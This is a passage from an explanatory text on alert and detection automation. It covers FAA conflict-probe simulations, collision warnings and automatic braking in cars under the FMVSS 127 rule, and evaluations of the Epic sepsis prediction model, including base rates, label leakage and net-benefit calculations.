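The FAA followed its 2012 analysis with a simulation. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016), eight certified controllers each worked alone on a busy sector near Indianapolis, in 12 runs of 50 minutes. The probe's warnings appeared either on the associate's display alone or on both displays. The team planned to vary the probe's reliability over five levels to find the lowest that controllers would accept.

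That part of the experiment failed because the settings that were meant to vary stayed constant, owing to set-up errors. Most of the analysis uses only six of the 12 runs. The constant settings happened to make the probe less reliable than the one in service, so the team could still see how controllers coped with an unreliable one.

The controllers coped well, and they used the probe only when it was on the radar display. When its warnings appeared there, the average time they took to correct a poor altitude instruction fell by more than half. Some controllers also used the probe in a way nobody had prescribed. One typed in a new altitude for an aircraft before telling the pilot, got a red alert, saw that the change would cause a new conflict, and turned the aircraft 10 degrees instead. In another run, with warnings only on the associate's display, a controller sent an aircraft down towards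 another one. Nobody noticed the probe's red alert, and the Conflict Alert came several minutes later.

Despite its benefits, the probe had drawbacks under the framework's primary criteria. Observers rated controllers slightly lower on situation awareness when the radar display included the probe, because the controllers tended to react to it instead of searching for conflicts themselves. The controllers' ratings of their own workload did not fall. Instructors also worried that trainees who always see predicted conflicts never have to show that they can find one. So even if the probe is reliable enough, a designer could have reason to choose a level of automation below the framework's upper limit.

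Controllers complained of nuisance alerts only when they used the old software on the radar display. One of them, with 11 alerts in the list, remarked that it was "almost giving me too many alerts now". The improved software differed in more than its predictions. The old version put yellow alerts on the radar display, and the new version showed only red ones there. It also showed *muted* alerts, which concern a part of the route that the controller has not yet cleared. Willems and colleagues point out that most false alerts appear as yellow, so leaving yellow alerts off may have helped more than better prediction did. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

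Hiding the yellow alerts from the radar display has the same effect as raising the alert threshold, and controllers noticed the missing alerts. "How are you two not red?" one asked about a pair of aircraft that would pass about 6 miles apart. The probe had flagged the pair in yellow on the associate's display, but the alert did not appear on the radar display, so the controller thought the probe had missed the pair. Several controllers wanted some warning of near-conflicts, though their preferred distances ranged from 5.5 to 8 miles. These warnings would make the detector more useful to them, but would count as false alarms under the official definition and so lower its measured reliability.

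The improved software reduced errors partly by delaying some alerts. The old probe calculated the likelihood of a conflict once, then held the alert until the conflict was close enough to display. The new one recalculates the likelihood just before displaying the alert, and delays it if the likelihood is now below the threshold for the time remaining. When the conflict is still many minutes away, a short delay does little harm and gives the software fresher data. An automatic pull-up, which can wait longer than a warning to the pilot, has the same advantage, but here the controller still makes the decision.

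Willems and colleagues concluded that controllers would probably accept a radar display with red alerts only. Their simulation had only eight participants, all from a team that advises the FAA on this system. The participants averaged 26 years of experience, and the researchers thought they might be more likely than most to find fault with the software. Observers also occasionally helped them. Still, the simulation was more useful for the decision than the laboratory pass mark had been, because it showed which alerts bothered controllers and what they would do with the rest.

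### From predicting conflicts to resolving them

Researchers have since moved on to software that also proposes a solution, such as a new heading or altitude. This is decision automation at level 4, the framework's limit for risky decisions. The software can now err by flagging the wrong aircraft, or by flagging the right ones and proposing a turn that creates another conflict.

Early results are favourable. In an FAA simulation, controllers with such advisories solved potential conflicts quickly, and most of their ratings favoured the tool. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, an experiment with 24 participants, examined how far the findings on imperfect alerts apply when the aid also recommends a resolution, and found benefits even from an imperfect aid. The experiments on wrong advice in other fields are still a reason for caution.

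Controllers also have to be willing to take the advice. Two controllers may solve the same conflict differently, one by turning an aircraft and the other by changing an altitude, and both may distrust a computer that solves it another way. Some current research therefore tailors advisories to the individual, for example with machine learning models trained on the controller's own past solutions. This will probably raise acceptance, but it could make the advice less useful as a check, because a model that has learned a controller's habits may also miss the problems she misses, and its agreement would then be little evidence that her solution is sound.

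Machine learning has the same counting problem. A model trained on recorded traffic can be right about more than 99% of aircraft pairs by never predicting a conflict. Its developers must still choose which harmless pairs to include, both when they train it and when they report its accuracy.

A more ambitious proposal is to let software control whole flights, beginning with simple ones that need little monitoring. This fits the framework, which allows high automation when risk is low, but the risk in air traffic control depends on how pairs of aircraft interact. An uneventful flight controlled by the computer can come into conflict with one handled by the controller, and someone then has to decide which aircraft should move. Researchers call these *mixed conflicts*, and their models of how controllers would handle them still need testing. If a mixed conflict counts as high risk, the controller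 would make the decision under the framework, despite having paid less attention to one of the aircraft because the computer was controlling it.

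## Collision warnings and automatic braking in cars

Unlike an air traffic controller, who is already watching the traffic when an alert sounds, a driver may be looking at a phone when the car in front brakes. Carmakers install forward collision warnings for such moments. A radar or camera tracks the vehicle ahead, software estimates whether the two vehicles will collide, and an alarm sounds if the risk seems high enough. Most new cars can also brake automatically. The warning and braking systems can share the same sensors, but a false alarm only makes a noise, whereas braking in error stops the car suddenly in traffic.

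### The base rate problem

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined such warnings at a time when engineers already had cheap, reliable radars and accurate detection software. They argued that collisions are so rare that even a very good system would give mostly false alarms, as the detector in the 1998 panel's calculation did. Drivers had also disliked false warnings from other technologies, so the alarms might lose much of their effect.

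The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. With p for the base rate and f for the false alarm rate, as in the expected cost formula, and h for the hit rate, true alarms make up a share p·h of all cases and false alarms a share (1 − p)·f, so

positive predictive value = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real threat, and the system catches 99.9% of threats and gives an alarm in 1% of harmless cases. The positive predictive value is then 0.000999 / (0.000999 + 0.00999), or about 9%. The driver hears ten false alarms for every true one, even though the system's false alarm rate is much lower than the panel's.

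Writing the rule in terms of odds makes it easier to see which inputs matter:

odds that an alarm is true = p / (1 − p) × h / f

Before the alarm, the odds of a threat are 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies them by 99.9, which gives odds of 1 to 10. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
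| None | 9% | 10 |
| Hit rate rises to 100% | 9% | 10 |
| Hit rate falls to 50% | 5% | 20 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 50% | 1 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 91% | 0.1 |
| Base rate rises to 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 |
| Base rate falls to 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

Engineers gain a great deal by reducing the false alarm rate and almost nothing by catching the last few threats. But a tenfold reduction in the false alarm rate is cancelled out if threats become ten times rarer.

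Driving doesn't divide naturally into cases, though. The software reassesses the road continually, so an analyst can get almost any base rate by choosing how to divide the time, much as the conflict probe's reliability depended on how wide a circle the FAA's engineers drew. Counting alarms per mile avoids this problem. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a warning system switched on. They received about one warning per 100 miles, including 0.45 false alarms. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would get about 120 warnings, 54 of them false.

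By that count, more than half of the warnings were not false, far more than 9%, but very few of them can have preceded a collision. The United States had over six million collisions in 2005, about 22% of them rear-end collisions. Americans drove roughly three trillion miles that year, so there was about one rear-end collision for every 2.3 million miles. At one warning per 100 miles, even a system that warned of every rear-end collision would give about 23,000 warnings per collision. The share of true alarms therefore depends heavily on whether a "threat" means a collision or any situation that calls for braking.

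### Alarms that make sense to the driver

Lees and Lee distinguished two kinds of alarm that would both count as false alarms in signal detection theory. In their terms, a *false alarm* has no cause that the driver can see, and seems random. An *unnecessary alarm* has a visible cause that the designer considered dangerous but the driver did not. For example, a truck may drift into the driver's lane and then move back. The system works as intended when it warns about the truck, but the driver already has the situation under control.

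To see whether the difference matters, the researchers put 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a simulator for about 27 minutes. Everyone met the same 17 events on a city road. Twelve were harmless, such as a parking car that straightened itself, and five required the driver to brake or steer. The researchers split the drivers into four groups of 16. One group had no warning system, and a second had an accurate system that warned only of the five real threats. The other two groups had systems that warned of the real threats but also gave 12 extra alarms. One system gave them at the harmless events, and the other gave them 100 metres before or after. For both systems, 5 of the 17 alarms (29%) were therefore correct. Half of each group also did a distracting search task on a touchscreen.

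| | Accurate system | With unnecessary alarms | With false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms for real threats | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other alarms | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Drivers braked after the other alarms | – | 82% | 35% |
| Average speed lost after the other alarms | – | 7.5 mph | 0.5 mph |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Drivers without any alarm often braked for the harmless events too, so part of the difference in braking came from the events themselves. But drivers braked for these events more often with the unnecessary alarms than without. The more important difference came later, during four real threats that developed slowly enough for drivers to watch. During these, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than every other group. Those who had received false alarms slowed down less and swerved more often than drivers with the accurate system,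 much like drivers with no system.

Distracted drivers lifted their foot from the accelerator sooner with any of the three systems, even the one with false alarms, than with none. Among undistracted drivers, those with the accurate system reacted more slowly than those without a system. Lees and Lee suggest that people with an accurate system may wait for the warning before they respond. If so, an occasional unnecessary alarm might keep a driver more alert than perfect accuracy would.

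That conclusion would be premature. The groups were small, and warnings made no detectable difference to how drivers handled the fifth threat, a parked car that pulled out suddenly. Collisions were rare and spread fairly evenly across the groups. The drivers also used the system for less than half an hour and heard about one alarm per mile, roughly a hundred times the rate in the field test. Unnecessary alarms may teach drivers how the system works in the first week but only annoy them by the second year. The experiment better supports Lees and Lee's narrower recommendation that designers put more effort into removing alarms without a visible cause than into removing unnecessary ones.

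Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, divide unnecessary warnings further. A bus driver may be warned about a pedestrian who is walking towards the bus but waving it on, so the driver thinks the situation is safe. The driver may also be warned about a real danger after starting to brake for it. Nadler and colleagues count both warnings as hits because drivers understand them and such warnings build trust.

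They support this with surveys by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. In one, 43% of drivers said they had received a collision warning when they saw no risk of a crash, but only 21% disliked the false or unnecessary warnings. In another, the figures were 61% and 12%. These are percentages of drivers, not warnings, so a driver who gets one unnecessary warning a year counts the same as a driver who gets one a day. The surveys also had no question about which warnings had an understandable cause.

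Counting unnecessary warnings as hits raises a system's positive predictive value without changing what the driver hears. Reporting them separately would be clearer and would let a designer assign each kind of warning its own penalty, with a higher one for alarms that weaken the driver's response to later threats.

### Warning early and warning needlessly

Some unnecessary warnings are unavoidable because a driver needs time to react. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier warning gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is also more likely to be unnecessary. This can happen because of a sensor error or because the hazard goes away by itself.

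A calculation shows how much earlier the warning has to come. A car at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop. If a stationary car is exactly that far ahead and the moving car keeps its present speed, it will hit the stationary car after a time of v / (2a). The table assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react.

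| Speed | Latest moment to start braking | Latest moment to warn the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.7 seconds before impact | 2.2 seconds |
| 45 mph | 1.3 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 62 mph | 1.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

At 62 mph, the warning has to sound when the stationary car is 90 metres away. An attentive driver may have seen it long before and be about to brake or change lanes. The warning is necessary only if she hasn't seen the car, and a system that monitors only the road can't detect whether she has. A system that also tracks her gaze could delay the warning while she is watching the road and give it earlier when she looks away. This would reduce unnecessary warnings without giving a distracted driver less time to react.

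Nadler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an expected cost calculation for a bus that warns its driver of pedestrians. They consider three settings for the warning system and assume ten true threats per 100 miles. They also assume that the bus strikes the pedestrian in 0.1% of cases where the system warns of a true threat and 10% of cases where it misses one, that 1% of false alarms end in a strike, and that each strike costs $2 million.

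| False alarms per 100 miles | Hits | Misses | Expected cost | Expected cost if 0.1% of false alarms end in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | $456,000 | $420,000 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | $278,000 | $224,000 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 0.1 | $439,800 | $79,800 |

The middle setting is best on their assumptions. But these make a strike ten times as likely after a false alarm as after a true one, which seems high even if a false alarm can distract the driver from someone else. If the two risks are equal, the most sensitive setting is best by far (last column). The best setting therefore depends on how dangerous a false alarm is, and there is little evidence on that.

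The formula also leaves out harm that Nadler and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the paper. A bus driver who trusts the system may brake hard at a false alarm and throw standing passengers to the floor. They also expect the risk of hitting a pedestrian after each kind of alarm to change with the mix of alarms, because drivers who rarely hear a false alarm may stop looking for pedestrians the system has missed.

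### When the car applies the brakes

At 62 mph, a car travels about 42 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Automatic braking saves nearly all of that distance, so it falls under the 2000 framework's exception for emergencies that leave a person too little time to react. A car that brakes without warning, so that the driver finds out only by feeling the jolt, is at level 7 on the ten-level scale. If it sounds an alarm first and gives the driver time to respond, it is closer to level 6.

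Moving from warnings to automatic braking also removes the driver's check on false alarms. In the simulator, drivers braked after only 35% of false alarms and lost very little speed when they did, because they looked at the road and saw no reason to stop. With automatic braking, the same detector error stops the car, and the driver behind, who may not expect it, has to react in time to avoid a collision.

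Most systems therefore warn the driver while she still has time to respond, and brake only if she doesn't. A false activation does more harm than a false warning, so the system needs stronger evidence before it brakes, and it can gather some by waiting. After an alarm from the detector in the first example, the odds of a real threat are 1 to 10. Suppose that over the next second and a half the gap keeps closing and the driver neither brakes nor steers. If this is 100 times as likely when the threat is real as when it isn't, the odds rise to 10 to 1, and about 91% of activations are justified.

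The second look is much less useful if it repeats the error of the first. Software that mistakes a bridge for a stopped truck will probably still do so a second later, and a driver who sees only an empty road will not brake, so she will appear inattentive. A second sensor of a different type helps more, unless the bridge causes the same error in both.

The faster a car is going, the earlier it must brake to avoid hitting a stopped car. A driver can instead steer round the stopped car, which takes about a second at most speeds because the time depends mainly on how far the car has to move sideways. At 25 mph, a car with automatic braking can wait until 0.7 seconds before impact, when it is too late to steer. At 62 mph, it has to brake 1.8 seconds before impact, when an attentive driver could still swerve and may be about to. If it waits until one second before impact at that speed, it will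 still be going about 41 mph when it hits the stopped car. Auto GCAS can usually wait until the pilot has almost no other way to avoid a crash, but a car that must avoid every collision at motorway speed has to act earlier, so it will sometimes brake for drivers who did not need it.

### The American standard

The dispute over how early cars should brake is now about a federal rule. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) for new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main requirements. A vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. When a collision is imminent, it must also brake automatically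 at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. The 90 mph rule requires braking but not avoiding the collision, since slowing down still makes the impact less severe.

Each car must also give an audible and a visible warning. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* adds that the car must tell the driver about malfunctions, and that the requirement to warn and brake for other vehicles begins at 6.2 mph. Because the rule requires both a warning and automatic braking, a carmaker cannot choose the warning alone.

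The standard also includes two tests to limit false activations (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails either test if automatic braking adds a deceleration of 0.25 g or more. Both situations can cause false detections, because the plate reflects radar strongly and the parked cars are close to the car's path but not in it.

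These tests are much weaker evidence about false alarms than the collision tests are about misses. A test track can reproduce the main ways of hitting a stopped car or a pedestrian fairly well, but not everything harmless that a car passes in a year. A manufacturer could also pass the collision tests more easily by making the brakes more sensitive, and the extra false activations might appear only on public roads. Testers would need about 300,000 miles without a false activation to show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely less than once in 100,000 miles.

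Even that rate might not be low enough. If the standard caused one extra false activation per 100,000 miles, Americans would experience about 30 million of them a year once every car complied. NHTSA projects that the standard will save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries annually. If one in 1,250 of the extra activations injured someone, they would cancel that reduction in injuries. Most false activations are probably too short or too far from other traffic to hurt anyone, but a regulator still needs to measure both their frequency and their consequences.

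### Crashes prevented and unwanted braking

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has measured the benefit fairly directly by comparing rates of police-reported crashes for cars with and without the systems. It credits forward collision warning alone with reducing rear-end crashes by about a quarter, and warning combined with automatic braking with reducing them by about half. The difference is a strong argument for the higher level of automation, although drivers who choose to buy safety equipment may also be more careful than others. The data mostly come from older systems, which did not have to meet the new standard.

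Current systems still have clear gaps. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light. Automotive Fleet reported in November 2026 that the motoring organisation AAA had tested four 2026 models and found gaps in automatic braking's ability to prevent crashes at intersections. Track tests like these can reveal a system's current limits but don't measure how many crashes it prevents on the road, and four cars are a very small sample.

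The evidence on unwanted braking is much poorer, and some of it concerns heavy trucks, which FMVSS 127 doesn't cover. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking press, reports that some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane and that the investigation was still active in November 2026. Truck drivers have also told regulators about false activations from overpass shadows and from guardrails on curves.

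A false activation can do more harm in a truck than in a car. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver on a snowy Michigan highway whose truck braked falsely, jackknifed and nearly hit the median. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, and its braking depends on the load. Liquid in a tanker, for example, moves when the truck slows. The best threshold for a car may therefore be too sensitive for a truck, even if their detectors are equally good.

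Eighteen complaints justify an investigation but don't establish a rate. Calculating one requires the number of miles the trucks drove, and many drivers never complain to a regulator. Others may report a justified activation as false because they didn't see the hazard. Truckers' organisations oppose a mandate for heavy trucks and collect the accounts that support their case. Vehicles that recorded each activation and the sensor data from the seconds before it would give much better evidence. Investigators could then classify the activations as justified, unnecessary or false and divide each total by the miles driven.

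### The fight over the deadline

Carmakers had made automatic braking common before the rule. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit it to nearly all their American vehicles by 2022, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95% of them, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. They object to the performance the rule requires. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and others, says the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology. It calls the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and warns that cars will brake unpredictably.

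The arithmetic above supports part of this, because avoiding a stopped car at 62 mph requires braking while the driver could still steer around it. It doesn't show how often unwanted braking would occur, which depends on how well the software predicts what the driver will do. The carmakers also have a financial interest in a weaker rule. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would cost $354 million a year and bring net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes.

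The Alliance and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. The agency's reply, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in a test with a pedestrian hidden from view, and denied most of the other requests. In January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. The new administration ordered a general review of pending regulations three days later, and in February the court put the case on hold at the government's request. Harris and colleagues reported that it was still on hold in April 2026.

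On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from September 2030 to September 2032. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. CollisionWeek reports that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The old dates remain in force unless NHTSA completes the change, although some trade publications described the deadline as already extended.

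FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and set out how to check that a car detects its own malfunctions. NHTSA has asked for comments on further technical changes. In SlashGear's interpretation, the agency might reconsider the mandate if carmakers or others can show that unexpected braking poses a significant safety risk.

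## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Software that predicts illness can work well in one hospital and badly in another, because patients, record-keeping and medical habits differ between hospitals. Braking software, by contrast, works with the same physics on every road. Researchers have tested one illness-prediction program in many places. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

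Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment improves survival, but early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate also occur in many patients without sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the electronic record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, which appeared in 2018.

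### The first independent test

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model. The sample was 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the NHLBI, the federal institute that supported the research. The researchers defined sepsis by criteria from Medicare and the CDC, and 2,552 stays, or 7%, met that definition. The hospital used a threshold score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

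The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the other rates, which imply roughly these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,100 | 6,950 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,800 | 31,500 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,900 | 38,450 |

The hit rate, which medical researchers call sensitivity, was therefore 33%. The model flagged 18% of all stays, and 12% of the flags were correct. A program that flagged 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, and 7% of its flags would have been correct, so the model did a little less than twice as well as chance.

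Researchers usually judge such models by the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

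Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while attending doctors and nurses should have a higher one. This is a fair point about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two thirds missed at 6. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

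The researchers complained that the model found only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic defended the model by pointing to 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Since 183 is 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, both figures seem to describe the same patients. They also imply that clinicians had caught about 660 of the 843 sepsis patients the model identified without its help.

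In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap between the two AUROCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and its timing but wasn't wrong.

### Alerts that come too late

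The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor's order for them could push a patient's score over the alert threshold. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics at one o'clock, and the antibiotics trigger an alert. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at three, the alert counts as a hit with two hours' warning, although the doctor was already treating the infection. Researchers call this *label leakage*.

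Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the same model three times, discarding more of the late predictions each time. For the last row, they kept only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, the last two being common tests for suspected sepsis.

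| Predictions included | AUROC | Hit rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, alerts were true about as often as if the patients had been picked at random. This matters for most cases, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the model's inputs had unintentionally encoded the clinicians' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

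Leakage probably explains only part of the decline. Clinicians also have less information about a patient earlier in a stay, which may make sepsis harder to predict. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored clinicians' orders. When they discarded the later predictions, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The extra fall of about 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much of the decline came from Epic's model relying on orders.

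The third row also uses a strict test, because a doctor who has ordered a blood culture may still wait an hour before giving antibiotics, and an alert in that hour could shorten the delay. But this test comes closer than the usual one to measuring whether an alert gives clinicians new information. This matters because a detector reduces the cost of misses in the expected cost formula only if it catches cases that clinicians would otherwise have missed or treated later.

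### Net benefit

Neither AUROC nor positive predictive value shows whether an alert is worth having, because neither includes the costs of errors. Net benefit does. For n patients, of whom TP receive true alerts and FP receive false ones,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

Here t is the lowest risk of sepsis at which a clinician would treat, and it reflects how she weighs the two errors. The rule for minimizing a detector's expected cost gives t = C_F / (C_M + C_F), so t/(1 − t) = C_F/C_M. A doctor who would treat at a risk of 10% therefore acts as if missing a case were nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. Net benefit is how much the alerts reduce expected cost compared with never alerting, measured in units of the cost of one missed case.

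Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, provide the numbers for an example. They tested the second version of Epic's model, which appeared in 2022, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. At a threshold of 25, it caught 650 of 1,049 sepsis cases and correctly stayed silent for 87.6% of the other patients, which leaves about 3,832 false alarms. With t at 5%, the net benefit is

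650/31,951 − (3,832/31,951) × 0.0526 = 0.0203 − 0.0063 = 0.0140

This is worth as much as finding 14 cases of sepsis per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. Treating no one always scores zero. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of t and adds a policy of treating everyone.

| Risk at which the clinician would treat (t) | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Net benefit per 1,000 stays, following the alerts | Net benefit per 1,000 stays, treating everyone |
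|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 19.1 | 23.1 |
| 2% | 49 | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| 5% | 19 | 14.0 | −18.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.0 | −74.6 |
| 20% | 4 | −9.6 | −209.0 |

Following the alerts is the best of the three policies only when t is between about 1.5% and 14.5%. The upper limit is the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true. If a clinician would treat only at a higher risk than that, an alert isn't enough to justify treatment. The lower limit is the share of patients without an alert who develop sepsis. If that risk is high enough to justify treatment, she should treat patients with or without an alert.

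The right value of t depends on what the hospital does in response to an alert. If a nurse spends five minutes at the bedside, a false alarm does little harm, so a t of 2% may be reasonable. Strong antibiotics have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, so a doctor would want a higher t before giving them. The same detector could therefore justify a bedside check but not an automatic order for antibiotics. A designer needs a separate calculation to choose the level of automation for each step.

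The example favors the model because it counts all 650 hits as benefits. Suppose instead that only 22% of them alerted clinicians to sepsis they hadn't already recognized, and that the other hits brought neither benefit nor harm. The 2021 figures imply that share for the first version (183 of 843). Under these assumptions, the upper limit for t would fall from 14.5% to about 3.6%. A bedside check might still be worthwhile, but treatment based on the alert alone would be much harder to justify.

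### Whether alerts save lives

A positive net benefit still depends on staff responding to the alerts and on their response helping patients. The best-known evidence comes from a 2022 study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) by Roy Adams and colleagues. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The study focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics, so late alerts didn't inflate the result.

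Physician's Weekly reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Those figures imply a fall from about 17.6% to 14.3%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a reduction of 4.5 points for patients whom the system also marked as high risk. It notes that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a company in this field.

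However, the study compared prompt and slow responses to the same alert, not hospitals with and without TREWS, so it is better evidence for prompt treatment than for the software. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented. But an understaffed ward may be slow both to confirm alerts and to provide other care, and adjusting for illness doesn't correct for that.

In 2024 an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that users of the company's sepsis model had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The 44% figure matches a before-and-after study that Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider prone to bias. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and hospitals that look harder for sepsis find milder cases. Adding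 patients who would have survived anyway lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if the model saves no one. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

Results across alert systems are more encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%), but no clear difference in admissions to intensive care. A pooled figure can't show that a particular detector will help a particular hospital, because the benefit also depends on how slowly staff recognised sepsis before the alerts were introduced.

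Randomised trials offer a better test of cause and effect. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one at a hospital in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster treatment should help patients, but it is not itself a health outcome. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured the clinical effects of an alert, and the rest only built or validated models.

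### One model, four health systems

The second version of Epic's model is a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had each tuned it locally. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

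| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model was clearly better than the old one, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians had acted. Epic's own figures for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones this time.

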